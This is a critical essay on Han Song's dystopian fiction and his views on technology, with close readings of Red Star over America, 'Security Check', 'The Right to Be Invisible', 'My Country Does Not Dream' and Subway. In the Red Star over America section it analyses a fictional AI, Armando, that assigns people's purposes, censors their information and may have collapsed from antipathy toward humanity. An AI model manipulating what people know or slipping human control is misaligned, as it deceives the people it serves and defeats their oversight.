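# Machines, surveillance and the dehumanized subject in Han Song's fiction

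## Han Song's career and what he says about technology

Han Song (韩松), born in Chongqing in 1965, is a Chinese science fiction writer who has also worked since 1991 as a journalist at Xinhua, China's state news agency. He has won the Galaxy Award, one of the main Chinese prizes for science fiction, six times. Dark Moon Books' *A Bibliography of English Language Fiction for Han Song*, which runs to March 2019, lists about 130 short pieces and ten novels. Two are minor, a children's book and an early collaboration. The other eight are *Red Star over America* (2000), *Red Ocean* (2004), *Subway* (2010), *High-Speed Rail* (2012), *Track* (2013) and the Hospital trilogy (2016–18). Most of these are bleak, and in many of them a system that nobody inside it understands decides where people go, what work they do and what is wrong with them. The system sometimes includes an artificial mind, but more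 often its machinery consists of ordinary things such as trains, scanners, drugs and hospital wards.

Han Song was young when a children's newspaper in Chongqing printed his "Panda Yuyu" in 1982, and by 1987 the magazine that later became *Science Fiction World* was accepting his stories. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Han Song*, he studied English and journalism at Wuhan University from 1984 to 1991, then joined *Oriental Outlook*, a government-owned weekly, where he wrote about social trends and new science. This work led to a non-fiction book on cloning, *Artificial Humans* (1997). The writers' organization PEN America writes in *Han Song* that his job makes him "observe much and say little", and that fiction is his outlet. Han told Chitralekha Basu in a March 2011 interview for *China Daily* that a journalist in China already lives in a science fiction world.

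Critics place Han Song in the New Wave, the darker, experimental science fiction that Chinese authors have written since about 1989. It questions the progress that older Chinese science fiction often promoted. Loïc Aloisio, in *Han Song*, a French-language survey of the author's fiction, applies the label both to writers who began publishing in the early 1990s and to writers born in those years.

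China's literary world was slow to notice Han. In The Wire China's *Mingwei Song on the New Wave of Chinese Science Fiction* (2021), the scholar Mingwei Song recalls a 2010 conference, run by Fudan and Harvard universities, where Han and the younger writer Fei Dao were awkward outsiders among famous novelists such as Mo Yan and Yu Hua. The conference helped turn Song's interest in science fiction from a hobby into research. His book *Fear of Seeing* (2023) shares its title with a 2002 story by Han. According to Wellesley Magazine, the book presents science fiction as a way to expose what mass media and state propaganda cover up, with *Hospital* as Song's example. That description probably fits Han's work, even though he is an employee of Xinhua, the state news agency.

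The New Wave's suspicion of progress has an older source in Lu Xun (1881–1936), the founder of modern Chinese literature. He gave up medicine for writing because he thought curing bodies was little use while minds stayed sick. Han borrows two of his images. The first comes from "A Madman's Diary" (1918), in which a man reads his country's histories and sees the words "eat people" between the lines. The second is a windowless iron house full of sleepers who will soon suffocate. Lu Xun wonders whether waking them would be kind.

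Han tends to make Lu Xun's metaphor of cannibalism literal. In *Red Ocean*, nuclear war has ruined the land and the survivors live under the sea in re-engineered bodies. In Aloisio's summary, each generation feeds on the blood of the ones before and after it. Han's sleepwalkers and sealed-in passengers draw on Lu Xun's image of the iron house. Lu Xun held on to the hope that the sleepers, once awake, might break the walls, but Han's characters mostly wake to find out how little they can do.

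Aloisio describes Han Song's typical hero as a weak, repressed man who knows less than the people around him and realizes at the end that forces beyond his understanding have been arranging everyone's fate. Han often makes this unreliable character the narrator, or tells the story through documents that nobody can check. "Tombs of the Universe" begins with an archaeologist of the far future who studies the graves of early space explorers, and ends with a farewell letter by the last builder of those graves. *Red Star over America* is a memoir that its narrator writes sixty years after the events. Even the chapter titles in *Red Ocean* mislead. The part called "Our Future" is about figures from Chinese history, including the fifteenth-century navigator Zheng He. Readers therefore can't simply take the narrator's view of a machine as Han's, because the narrator is usually confused about it too.

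### What mainland publishers have printed

Han's breakthrough was "Tombs of the Universe" (宇宙墓碑, also translated as "Gravestone of the Universe"). It surely dates from 1991, the year given in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and by Dark Moon Books. Some biographical notes wrongly say that the Taiwanese magazine *Huanxiang* (*Mirage* or *Illusion* in English) published it in 1981, ten years before it reached mainland readers. Han was a schoolboy in 1981, and the magazine did not yet exist. *The Long and Winding Road to Science Fiction* (2007), a history of the genre in Taiwan, lists eight issues, from 1990 to 1993.

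*Science Fiction World* reprinted the story on the mainland in 1992, so it did not wait ten years. Han's first story collection did wait about that long. Some of its stories date from 1987 and 1988, but Basu reports that publishers found the book "too dark". Xinhua Publishing House, an arm of Han's employer, published it in 1998.

It is less clear how far the authorities have banned Han's work. *Cultural Exchange*, a 2012 article in the Los Angeles Times, reported that "the majority of Han's novels are banned", but also mentioned that a revised edition of *Red Star over America* had come out that January. Dark Moon Books lists a mainland publisher for each of the eight major novels, and three for *Red Star over America*, in Heilongjiang, Shanghai and Jiangsu. Shanghai Literature and Art Publishing House published the Hospital trilogy at a volume a year from 2016 to 2018, and Michael Berry's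 English translations followed from 2023. So the 2012 claim, which many later profiles repeat, can't mean that the state blocked publication of most of the novels.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction states that many of Han Song's works soon disappear from bookshops and survive in online copies, in Japanese translation or among Chinese readers abroad. It also suggests that his respectable post allows him not to be troubled by this.

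Han's short fiction has met more obstacles in China than his novels have. The clearest case is "My Country Does Not Dream", about a government that drugs its citizens. According to the encyclopedia, the story appeared in a magazine in 2007 and was quickly banned. Aloisio mentions it only as samizdat, the Soviet-era term for writing that circulates without official permission, and the earliest printing Dark Moon Books lists is in English, from 2020. "The Right to Be Invisible" also appeared first in English, in 2017, and was included in a mainland collection a year later. Aloisio adds that Han's official account on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, was once empty for several weeks and that Han could not log in to it.

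State-owned presses publish Han's books, but the books may disappear afterwards, and he keeps some of his sharpest stories out of print in China, by choice or necessity. Censorship is only part of the explanation. In *站在新起點上的「中托邦」* (roughly, "'Sinotopia' at a New Starting Point"; Han, 2022), he recalls a visiting Australian scholar asking whether politics or the market stood in the way of Chinese science fiction, and he replied that both did.

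The essay is typical of how Han Song talks about the state. He credits the Communist Party with the whole boom in science fiction, arguing that without Deng Xiaoping's reforms there would have been no science fiction and no Han Song, because hungry people have no reason to imagine the future. He lists the party secretaries and vice-governors who now attend science fiction conventions. Then he wonders whether the genre still needs Lu Xun's kind of doubt or might settle for amusing itself. One can read all of this as sincere, though it is funnier and sadder when read as irony.

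### What he has said about technology

Han's statements about technology outside his fiction span more than two decades and do not form a consistent doctrine. In *A Declaration of the Power of Imagination* (1999), a book of essays, he argued that China invented too little. According to Aloisio, he blamed centuries of feudal despotism for teaching people to avoid mistakes instead of aiming at excellence, and argued that a society that makes error impossible almost certainly makes innovation impossible too. Han also urged Chinese authors to bring some of their science fiction back from outer space to Earth, where Chinese society had plenty of unsolved problems.

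In 2011 Han told Basu that science, technology and modernization "are like alien entities" in Chinese culture. He said that fast development clashes with "core Asian values" and that people who embrace it turn themselves into monsters, which he called the only way to get along with Western ideas of progress. He expected a crisis in the West too, because he thought it could not sustain itself on its present values. Basu's article describes him as a "staunch nationalist at heart", a phrase the article itself puts in quotation marks.

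This interview is limited evidence of Han's views, because *China Daily* is a state newspaper for foreign readers, Han is a state journalist, and he never says which Asian values he means. Its nationalism is also hard to reconcile with the 1999 essays, in which the native tradition stifled people. Perhaps both views fit if China took over the products of science without the habits of mind that produced them, and those products now act on people who have no defence against them, but Han does not spell this out. The word "monsters" does express a definite idea, that adopting the technology is enough to deform a person, even if nobody uses a machine wickedly and no machine rebels.

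Han's fullest statement about technology is a speech he gave in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He spoke at an event on using technology for good, held by the Chinese internet company Tencent, which is why he keeps using the word "benevolence". The newsletter *Pekingnology* published the speech in English, cited here as Han, in *Han Song*. Han begins with the pandemic, saying that people had woken up in a world of masks and constant testing where everyone counted as a potential patient, much as in his novel *Hospital*, and that reality was overtaking science fiction.

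Some of the speech would please a technology company. Han said that science fiction supplies new concepts, wonders and worlds, so a firm might set up two laboratories, one for technology and one for ideas. He then turned to the drawbacks of living in a science fiction age, which is more characteristic of him. One is that the promised future arrives late. "A world full of intelligent robots remains far off", he said, and for years to come people would worry more about keeping their bodies alive than about virtual existence. He concluded from this delay that holding back or going slowly can sometimes be the kind thing to do. He also said that big data won't deliver complete knowledge, citing the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, whose answer to the ultimate question is 42, which nobody can interpret.

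He also warned that technology was fragile. Hackers had already broken into the control systems of smart cars, and he expected the same to happen with drones and medical equipment. He said machines and humans were coming to resemble each other, and that benevolence in this situation meant "staying humble and alert in all circumstances". The idea that humans are coming to resemble machines recalls the monsters of 2011, but it now applies to everybody and no longer involves Asian values.

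In the strangest passage, near the end, Han says he suspects that the future has become a life form of its own and invades the present without regard to human schedules. Technology, he says, is also becoming a kind of independent life, "breaking free from human manipulation" and evolving by itself. This makes more sense as a claim about technology as a whole, meaning all the products, networks and investments that push one another along. Together, these could escape human control even if none of them were intelligent. Read as a forecast about AI, the passage would conflict with what he had said about robots a few minutes earlier. Han doesn't explain how technology would break free, which a novelist at a corporate event need not do, and his only evidence is the pandemic. Still, he makes the claim in his own voice, not through a confused narrator.

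Three years later, Han was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to help him with stories. Vivian Wang reported in *The New York Times* in May 2025, in *A Science Fiction Writer Wrestles With China's Rise, and His Own Decline*, that he had begun doing so after a diagnosis of dementia. At first it dispirited him that the chatbot sometimes wrote a better story than he did, but he has since come to regard it as only a tool. That view is hard to reconcile with the speech, because an independent form of life would not be a tool.

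### Misuse or escape

Aloisio leans towards reading technology in Han's fiction as a tool. On this reading, it does harm because ordinary people as well as rulers misuse it, and Han fears that it will fall into the wrong hands. He is particularly fond of spoiling the subway, the high-speed train and the hospital, technologies that the government holds up as emblems of a modern China.

"Guide to Hunting Beauties" fits this reading. A company breeds women on an industrial scale and ships them to an island, where armed men pay to hunt them. Biology in the story is only a means of satisfying desires the customers already had. Aloisio quotes Han making a similar point outside his fiction, that human beings never got rid of their innate wickedness, that technology has only held it down, and that a spark of chaos will let it out again.

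"Regenerated Bricks" (2010) is harder to read as a story about the misuse of technology. Han based it on a real project by the architect Liu Jiakun, who designed building bricks made of rubble, wheat stalks, cement and sand after the Wenchuan earthquake of 2008. In the story the rubble includes human remains, and the bricks hold the souls of the dead. The bricks rebuild the disaster zone and revive the economy, and people love them so much that they begin to hope for another catastrophe. Eventually they seed planets with microbes and destroy them to get more material. People decide on every step, so this is a kind of misuse, but the story has no villain. The architect meant well and the buyers were grieving. The demand for bricks grows out of control, much like the technology described in the 2022 speech, which develops on its own without thinking.

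This difference affects how one reads the larger books. If the trouble is misuse, better rulers or better people could run the same machines safely, but if technology has escaped human control, changing the people at the top would achieve nothing, and Han's weak, baffled heroes see their position accurately. Armando, the artificial intelligence that manages China in *Red Star over America*, is the obvious place to test the two readings, because the machine works and most people are content with it.

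## An AI that runs a contented country: Red Star over America

Han Song wrote *Red Star over America* in 1998 and 1999 and set it in 2066, when China is the only superpower and the United States is bankrupt and close to civil war. A Chinese team flies to America for the world championship of the board game Go, which has replaced football as the world's favourite sport. According to the Los Angeles Times, the players are there to spread civilization.

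The title parodies *Red Star over China* (1937), by the American journalist Edgar Snow. Snow visited the Chinese communists at their base in Yan'an in 1936, and his book made them famous. In Han's book, a Chinese visitor reports on the backward Americans. Andreas Guder's *Chinesische Dystopien auf amerikanischem Boden* ("Chinese dystopias on American soil"), a chapter-by-chapter summary in German, explains that the Chinese translation of Snow's book first came out as *Notes on a Journey to the West*, to get round a ban by the Nationalist government. Han used that title for his first edition and the parody of Snow's original title for the revised edition.

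The fullest account of the novel in English is Hessel Tempelaar's master's thesis at Leiden University, *Social criticism in Han Song's science fiction* (2018). Nobody had translated the novel into English at the time.

### What Armando does

Armando is an artificial intelligence that became conscious during the twenty-first century and merged with the internet. Nobody in the book can explain how it became conscious. By 2066 a processor at the back of each person's head connects them to Armando, which does most of their thinking. Characters call it the "super-leader" and the heart of the world. One character describes Bill Gates as its forefather, so it isn't purely Chinese.

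Armando, the AI, starts directing people's lives very early. Tang Long, the sixteen-year-old narrator, was born from a test tube, and the government assigned him parents. Armando read his DNA and decided that his sole purpose in life was to play Go. Everyone in China has one such purpose. Tang is content with this arrangement and believes that only people whose lives are meaningless think about the meaning of life.

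Armando also decides what people know. In *回到魯迅* ("Return to Lu Xun"), a study of illness in recent Chinese fiction, Lai (2021) writes that Armando filters information to create an illusion of harmony and arranges each citizen's future, and that citizens lose independent thought as a result. In Boston, for example, Tang's companions discover that a massacre took place three hundred years earlier. Tang shakes his head, because he has never heard of any massacre in China. Guder reads this as an obvious allusion to the Japanese massacre in Nanjing, and to the 1989 killings in Beijing and the news blackout that followed them.

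Armando is also the virtual world where people spend most of their lives, leaving only for leisure trips. There is no crime or divorce, and at 120 people apply for euthanasia so as not to burden society. (Han later named Siming, the medical AI of *Exorcism*, after the god who decides when people die.) Tempelaar concludes that the country no longer needs a police state, because Armando has optimized everything and dissent has died out.

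One of Tang's speeches complicates this. When some bored teenagers ask him what China is like, he describes a huge garden where an Office for Climate and State of Mind makes every season feel like spring. Houses grow like trees as families need more room. Sixteen-year-olds speak eight foreign languages, though nobody reads foreign literature. Free-thinking musicians and poets are everywhere, he adds, and every so often a hailstorm destroys some of them to keep the mood of society under control. Tang presents this as another attraction, but it means that China does have dissenters, or at least people who might become dissenters, and uses the weather to control them.

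Tang's listeners are enchanted until a boy from Burma ends the conversation by remarking that people in China were still eating each other in the previous century. The remark echoes Lu Xun's theme of cannibalism. Tang doesn't tell them that he had often wanted to be free of the emptiness of life in Armando's network. He is a trillionaire and a national celebrity, about as well served by the system as anyone could be, yet he was not fully content even before anything went wrong.

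### A Go player without his network

On 25 March 2066, during the championship, terrorists blow up the dams that protect New York from the risen sea. The players are in the World Trade Center, which soon stands in open water. The Chinese team stays calm and tries to ask Armando for instructions, but the connection has failed. They get through for a while on an antique IBM computer. Tang then loses his own access port in the flood and can no longer contact Armando, the only authority he has known.

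A gang of armed Asian-American orphans pulls Tang out of the water. Their leader, a Japanese boy called Suzuki, has a chip in his head that still connects to what remains of Armando, and he holds press conferences to pass on whatever news he chooses. Tang can't understand why the others believe him. Lee, a Korean boy, replies that too much news pollutes the brain, and that he doesn't mind if Suzuki lies because he would never find out. Tang reluctantly admits that he had treated Armando's news the same way. This is one of the sharper scenes in the novel because it shows a short-sighted teenager with a monopoly on information receiving much the same trust as a superhuman intelligence.

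Tang's real transformation comes during the second American civil war. The Northern army captures him and keeps him as a lucky charm because its commander, Sam, reveres Chinese culture. Soldiers tie him to the outside of a giant war machine, where he passes out, has visions of stars devouring each other and wakes as a warrior. Soon afterwards he finds he can no longer play Go, and after some thought this feels like a liberation. He enjoys killing, and is sexually aroused as he stands over the bloody body of a woman soldier he has killed. When Suzuki, now his prisoner and conscript, fights badly, Tang cuts off his ears.

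The younger science fiction writer Fei Dao offers the best-known explanation, in an essay printed with the 2012 edition. As Tempelaar reports it, Go is an illusory form of warfare and represents the control by which Armando turned people into stiff robots. Tang was a killer by nature, and the game suppressed that nature. This agrees with Han's own remark that technology has only suppressed an innate human wickedness. It also implies, awkwardly, that Armando did some good by keeping boys like Tang playing Go instead of killing.

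Other passages fit that explanation less well. Sam tells Tang that his years of Go were preparation for becoming a great warrior. Earlier, Tang tells two friends he has made in America an old Chinese story about a man so absorbed in watching a game that a hundred years pass without his noticing. Horrified, they object that millions of people die during that one game, and that Go players must be darker at heart than the terrorists who caused the flood. On this view, Go had already trained Tang in the detachment he shows toward the bodies on the battlefield. That would explain better than a suppressed instinct why a pampered boy is so good at war. But Sam is a conspiracy theorist, and Han doesn't settle on either explanation.

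### Newman's tail

Tang crosses an America full of altered bodies. "Kennedybirds", named after their breeder, have human heads and bat bodies, and have wiped out the bald eagle. One of Suzuki's fighters, an Iranian, has two large horns. In the ruins of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the gang finds a dead girl who is half machine.

The most important of these figures is Newman, an Australian teenager whose father, a biophysicist, operated on him before and after birth and grafted on a bionic kangaroo tail. The tail is a kind of second brain that makes Newman a gifted Go player and stores three hundred years of American history and culture, which his father expected the country to lose. Newman earns food on the street by attaching the tail to strangers' foreheads with suction cups, which makes them forget the disaster for a while and feel proud to be American.

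Tempelaar notes that Newman knows all about the extermination of Native Americans but usually doesn't show it to customers who have come for the glory days. Like Armando, he connects people to an edited version of their country, although his customers come voluntarily and can unplug themselves. When Tang tries the tail, he is overwhelmed and has to stop, but it gives him his first inkling that Chinese history isn't the only history that matters.

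Newman's father designed his son in a laboratory for a purpose, much as the Chinese state designed Tang, and other people value the two for little else. Crowds worship Newman as the inheritor of American culture, and a band of dwarves threatens to chop off his tail unless he becomes their leader. A refuge for intellectuals offers to let him keep the copyright in American culture. He only wants his father to remove the tail, but the horned Iranian shoots Newman before that can happen. China would have banned a being like Newman outright, so Han hardly presents American freedom as the cure for Armando.

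### Which country is the target?

A patriotic reader could enjoy *Red Star over America* with few reservations. In it, America falls because of its own greed, racism and demagogy, and everyone there waits for a Chinese saviour. Publishers who had lost state subsidies noticed that such books had a market. In a 1994 survey by *China Youth Daily*, more than 80 per cent of a hundred thousand respondents named America as the country they disliked most.

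As evidence that Han meant it, Tempelaar cites a chapter of nineteen short essays that Han contributed in 1996 to *The Background of the Demonization of China*, a bestselling attack on the American media. Han had recently visited the United States. In one essay he asks whether a Cultural Revolution could happen there. In another he worries that McCarthyism, the persecution of suspected communists in the 1950s, might return and that mobs might burn Chinese homes. Both fears come true in the novel, where Americans drive out or murder their Asian neighbours and a show trial ends in the execution of President Emily.

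The essay on the Cultural Revolution also shows Han at his least reliable. He accuses *The Washington Post* of inventing a Chinese public that loves America in defiance of its government. As an example, he says the paper reported that the audience at a Beijing concert had requested Sousa's march "The Stars and Stripes Forever". Tempelaar checked the article and found only that the orchestra played the march as an encore. The audience's request appears only in Han's translation.

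The case for reading the novel as satire rests on the text itself. Tempelaar reads America and China as two Confucian terms, *luan* (chaos) and *zhi* (control), each carried to an extreme. Tang, a product of perfect control, is helpless outside it and vicious once he gets free. Guder goes further and thinks the novel, though ostensibly about America, is really about the condition of China.

Tempelaar concludes that Han is doing both, and this is surely right. The essays are good evidence that Han's anger at America was sincere, which fits the nationalism he expressed in interviews, but much weaker evidence that he admired a country like Armando's China. The hailstorm is hard to read as praise, and even in the angriest essay Han compares American madness to the Cultural Revolution, a Chinese disaster, which would be an odd choice for a pure propagandist.

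Han was still writing about the subject in 2022. In *站在新起點上的「中托邦」* he observes that much Chinese science fiction describes China ruling the world, and asks which existing novel a "Sinotopia" would most resemble. One candidate is Chan Koonchung's *The Fat Years*, in which over a billion people live in dreamlike happiness without having to think about anything, a description that also fits Armando's citizens.

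Tempelaar also compares the novel with the technology of 2018. He likens Armando to China's planned social credit system, which he expected could exclude people with low scores from society, and to the algorithms that show readers news they already agree with. The second comparison is closer, because a system of punishment is built on the expectation that people will misbehave, whereas Armando decides their purpose before they have done anything.

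### The collapse and the ending

Armando's connections falter when New York floods, and some weeks later it disappears. The children in Boston feel this as an inner chill and weep. Some of them think it has moved to a higher dimension. A crisis committee in Beijing can't establish whether hackers attacked Armando or it caused the failure itself. Experts had warned for years that its consciousness might not be friendly to people. Walking on Tiananmen Square, Director Zhang of the national information committee reflects that Armando collapsed because of an unconscious antipathy towards humanity, which he finds he can respect.

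Zhang's theory is only one man's guess, and Han never has Armando explain itself. If Zhang is right, Armando is an unusual case of technology escaping human control. It already ran everything, so it had no power left to seize, and it stopped. Better officials could not have prevented this, since the existing ones don't understand what happened. The book also includes ordinary misuse of technology. In 2029 a "thought poison" that changes people's convictions spread through America over Armando's network, after the American government had refused to take precautions. The system that had made one country docile thus helped to ruin another.

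The larger gap is that Han barely shows what the collapse does to China, where a population that lived almost entirely online has lost its whole world overnight. Suzuki announces with relish that China has fallen apart, but he is hardly a trustworthy source. The scenes in Beijing are mostly about how to help the Americans. Tiananmen Square is peaceful, and a student there is collecting money for the flood victims. Later, foreign governments appeal to China as the last stable nation, while its officials, who have practised only virtual warfare, reopen a twentieth-century telegraph network. Han never explains how people eat, what they do with the purpose Armando gave them, or whether they were better off with it.

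Tang gets home by undersea train with Susan, a Chinese-American girl from Suzuki's gang. His family, dressed in Native American costume, meets him. On the Shanghai waterfront, tens of thousands of people in the same costume stare with empty eyes at a copper-coloured sky and chant "Paradise!" Tang suddenly has a vision of an America that was never destroyed. He thinks, "I never went anywhere at all", and then doubts that too.

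As Tempelaar points out, this leaves open whether Armando ever collapsed and whether Tang ever left its virtual world. Sixty years later, Tang writes that the earth has become a paradise and that he is no longer Chinese, but he explains neither statement. If he never left, the flood, the war and his own cruelty may have been part of what Armando showed him.

Tempelaar is not sure how much of the confusion Han planned. The prologue promises pet demons and people with mechanical heads, but neither appears. It also promises acid-spitting game pieces, which Tempelaar counts as a loose end because they lead only to a smell of acid. The smell has a larger role in Guder's summary. It comes from the Go stones that Lee finds in Boston, while two large-headed strangers teach Tang new moves in his dreams, and it returns when Tang connects himself to Newman's tail.

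## Checkpoints, invisibility, drugged sleep and trains that do not stop

Guards, beauty salons and government officials, rather than a mind like Armando's, run the systems in Han's shorter fiction, though in *Subway* it is hard to say whether anyone does. The equipment is also closer to things readers already know, such as a bag scanner, a mobile phone network or the last train home.

### A necklace rebuilt atom by atom

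"Security Check" appeared in Chinese in 2014 and in Ken Liu's English translation in the American magazine *Clarkesworld* in 2015. It takes place in a future New York with subway stations in its theatres, bars and churches. io9's *Speculative Fiction Is All About Keeping It Real (and Sometimes Surreal)* reprinted the opening, in which the narrator, Louis, buys his wife a necklace for their twentieth anniversary. On the way home he has to put it through an X-ray machine while guards in black uniforms and red armbands watch. They stick a "safe" label on his chest. His wife forces a smile, tries the necklace on once and puts it away.

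A colleague called Hoffman has told Louis that the machine doesn't take X-rays. The government keeps whatever goes in and instantly prints a copy, atom by atom, without the dangerous parts. In the passage quoted in *Security Check (Louis learns about X-ray machines)*, petrol comes out as water and bullets as rubber. A computer holding harmful knowledge comes out with harmless information, much as Armando filters the news.

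Louis can't check any of this. A necklace was never dangerous, so the copy should be identical to the original, but it isn't the one he chose. What Hoffman told him is enough to spoil it as a present. The couple met twenty years earlier in a stampede, when a killer was loose in the subway, and she told him that she would feel safe with him however chaotic the world became. Now that the state makes everyone safe, he has nothing left to offer her.

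In the rest of *Security Check*, according to the University of Bergen's database of machine vision in art and fiction, Louis confesses to his wife that he plans to get round a checkpoint, and she reports him to the police. He goes to prison, the marriage ends, and after his release he moves to China, an even safer country, where he discovers a much larger security check. *Clarkesworld #107, August 2015*, Kimminau's review for Tangent Online, quotes a line that calls China "the freest country in the world" and compares the story's late turn to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the comic novel Han cited in his 2022 speech. China can be both safer and freer in the story if the larger check surrounds the whole country, so that nobody inside it has to queue.

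K. Tempest Bradford, who chose the story for io9, enjoyed it as "very nationalist", with a message of exceptionalism about a country other than America. The first half of the story supports this reading, but the bigger checkpoint in China makes it a strange boast. Beijing's real subway, unlike New York's, scans every passenger's bag, so Han has probably moved a Chinese routine abroad, where he can describe it more freely.

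The machine does nothing to Louis's own body, but his legs turn rubbery as soon as the guards look at him, and he takes off his jacket before anyone asks. The narration, as Kimminau quotes it, describes the terror of the checks as strong enough to "shatter all other terrors", and fear of the guards has replaced fear of the killer.

### The last visible man

In Han's "The Right to Be Invisible", people pay to disappear. Chen comes home to find some of the furniture gone and his wife audible but invisible. She has had the latest treatment at a beauty salon, and reminds him that he was always annoyed to see her anyway. His colleagues vanish next, though words keep appearing on their monitors, and then the office building vanishes.

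It is unclear who is behind the invisibility technology. Chen's colleague Wang has heard that a civil-military partnership developed it, but nobody forces it on customers. One director finds it convenient for taking bribes, while Wang says he wants something more spiritual. On Wang's last evening as a visible man, an invisible car runs him over. Chen is stunned for a moment, then walks away. Invisible thieves have already taken Chen's clothes and wallet, and the police have turned invisible and left their posts.

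When Chen finally wants the procedure, he can't find the salon. A projection of the upper half of a man in camouflage appears and shows him a document stripping him of his right to be invisible. The projection explains that everything can be seen only once everyone has become invisible, so one pair of eyes has to stay behind. When Chen asks who chose him, it tells him the question is meaningless, but when he asks whether it was chance, it says no.

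This reverses the usual picture of surveillance. In the panopticon, a prison which the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century, a hidden guard can see into every cell, and the prisoners behave because they never know when he is looking. Chen has the guard's job, but he is the only visible person in the world. He has no files, no power to punish and, for most of the story, nothing to look at. He eventually wonders whether invisible people everywhere are observing him. Being the observer is a penalty, which the document imposes by taking away a right that everyone else has.

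Chen wakes to find that the sun and stars have gone too. At that moment he sees everything, and "the truth was intolerable". Han doesn't describe what Chen sees. Chen decides to kill himself, which would remove the one pair of eyes. In the last line, this decision begins "the true transformation of space-time".

An earlier story, "Fear of Seeing" (2002), suggests what Chen's truth might look like. Mingwei Song discusses it in *再現「不可見」之物* ("Representing the invisible", 2016), an essay on the New Wave. A couple have a baby with ten eyes in its forehead, and a scientist connects its brain to a screen to show what it sees. The screen shows grey fog. After long study the scientist concludes that the fog is the real world, and the parents begin to wonder who has been producing the new flat and furniture they thought they saw.

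### A country that works in its sleep

Seeing is equally unwelcome in "My Country Does Not Dream", also known as "My Homeland Does Not Dream". The government in this story gives its citizens a drug that only keeps them going during the day. Aloisio's *Ma Patrie ne rêve pas* (2016), which introduces the story and includes a complete French translation, makes the mechanism clear.

Xiao Ji, an office worker, has woken up exhausted every morning for a month. So has everyone else in Beijing, though the censors have kept it out of the newspapers. Doctors calmly recommend a new pill against drowsiness, made by a state company that produced cannons and tanks until it nearly went bankrupt. Xiao Ji no longer dreams. He finishes work he can't remember doing, and his wife finds unfamiliar clothes in the wardrobe and accuses him of having a mistress.

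An American he meets in a bar gives him a small metal disc to wear behind his ear. At nine that evening a bell rings and the neighbours come out, dressed for work, with fixed stares. Buses take them to their offices, where even the laziest work hard, and later they crowd the shops and spend their savings. All 1.3 billion Chinese do this every night. The American explains that microwave generators, connected through the mobile phone networks, excite some centres of the sleeping brain and suppress others. Economic growth had fallen behind the government's plan, so the government decided that people should work and consume twice as much. American spy satellites detected the activity because China was the only bright patch on the dark side of the globe.

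The sleepwalkers do not know what happens to their bodies. Convicts handle nuclear waste and die without finding out how. Unemployed workers in red armbands beat religious believers, avant-garde writers and other suspect people to death while both killers and victims are asleep. When the workers kill too many, the police arrest them and, in daylight, show them videos of their own crimes. Through the American's hidden cameras, Xiao Ji learns that his wife spends her nights in a hotel suite with a senior official whom he knows from the television news. He ends up nearly as angry with the American as with the official.

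The state isn't the only one watching, and the person who tells Xiao Ji the truth has his own motives. He wants his Chinese contacts to wake their friends and colleagues, but Xiao Ji never wakes anybody. After agents of a National Committee of Darkness start to hunt him, Xiao Ji kills one with a brick, takes the man's gun and bursts into the hotel suite. The official, who is fully awake, tells him that China is divided by day and that a truly powerful China appears only at night. The official says sleepwalking has woken 1.3 billion people, and he has found a way to get the benefits of waking Lu Xun's sleepers while they stay asleep.

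Xiao Ji objects that nobody discussed it with the public, which briefly embarrasses the official. Then Xiao Ji catches himself nodding along and drops the gun. He drives away with his sleeping wife towards a place where people still have one choice, to sleep forever. That sounds like death, and Aloisio calls it a bitter kind of freedom.

A committee chose the policy and could cancel it, so this looks like a case of misuse. But the official denies that the decision was his, or even the government's, and calls it a necessary choice of the age and the people. He has a motive for saying so, since he is one of the few who sleep normally and he has another man's wife in his bed. Xiao Ji still finds the argument persuasive. In his essays on imagination, which Aloisio quotes, Han had already complained that people turn themselves into machines without noticing, and that if a machine wanted to dream,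 the dream would smell of machine oil.

Song dates the story to 2002 and, writing in 2016, describes it as still unpublished. Aloisio quotes an email in which Han says it could never be published openly because it criticized reality and satirized the country. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, however, reports a 2007 magazine printing. Perhaps the encyclopedia is wrong, or the printing was so short-lived that Han doesn't count it. The text also seems to have changed as it circulated online. In Song's summary, based on a copy from Han, the microwaves arrive with the national television news.

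### Passengers in bottles

*Subway* consists of five linked stories, four of which Han first published separately between 1997 and 2005. In the first, "Last Train", a civil servant called Lao Wang, who fills in forms every night, takes the last train home. Stations no longer appear, and his watch stops. The other passengers lie as if dead, and when he tries to shake one of them, his hand passes through. Song points out that a train on Beijing's loop line could in theory run forever.

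Faceless figures in grey overalls, the size of ten-year-olds, carry the passengers off the train and put each of them into a large glass bottle of green liquid. Lao Wang gets home and tries to warn people, but nobody believes him. He never learns who the figures work for. In the end he floats in a bottle himself, looking as satisfied as a baby in the womb.

In the second story, "Subway Alarm" or "Transformation Subway", Lao Wang's son-in-law is on another train that won't stop. A rock climber breaks a window and climbs along the outside to look into the other carriages. Time is racing, and a minute may equal a year. According to Huang Hsuan-chang's study of the whole book, *「幻境」與「科幻境」* ("Illusory realms and sci-fi realms", 2025), the climber finds that the passengers in one carriage have invented a new script, a hundred people in another have arranged themselves in concentric circles, and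 people elsewhere build houses out of human bones. Paper Republic's *地铁惊变 (lit. Subway Alarm)* lists an excerpt of the story in English.

The passengers in the climber's own carriage put their faith in technology after a scientist produces a portable energy converter. They become thin, naked apes with cherry-coloured skin. When the train finally arrives, the crowd pours out as ants, fish, trees and grass, and heads for different exits. According to Song, even the platform is an illusion created by an indescribable brain that Han does not explain further.

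The third story, "Symbols", is set in S City, a ruined Shanghai. Tiny flying cameras swarm through the streets and send data to a market research company's supercomputer. The rich have false gills in their cheeks to filter the air. Xiao Wu, who has lost his memory, goes down into the tunnels with a group of explorers to find out what happened to the missing passengers. Many have turned into something between a butterfly and a gecko, with a machine attached to the head and a red bar code on the buttock or thigh. They haul fungus and dig for ore. An experiment turns out to have caused the disaster. The government ran it in name, but an interplanetary company ran it in practice.

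Xiao Wu's companion Kaka changes too, and he smashes her to pieces. As he dies, he cries, "Children, save me!", and the children laugh at him. His cry reverses the last line of Lu Xun's "A Madman's Diary", "Save the children".

### Ghost stories, Coca-Cola and the Chinese Dream

Huang argues that these changing bodies come from classical Chinese tales of the strange, or *zhiguai*, and that Han uses them to resist capitalism and Western control over how people think. The best evidence for the link to *zhiguai* is a comparison of two versions of "Last Train". In the 1997 version the civil servant walks down to an ordinary platform, but in the book the platform resembles a giant tomb and the people waiting on it resemble gravestones.

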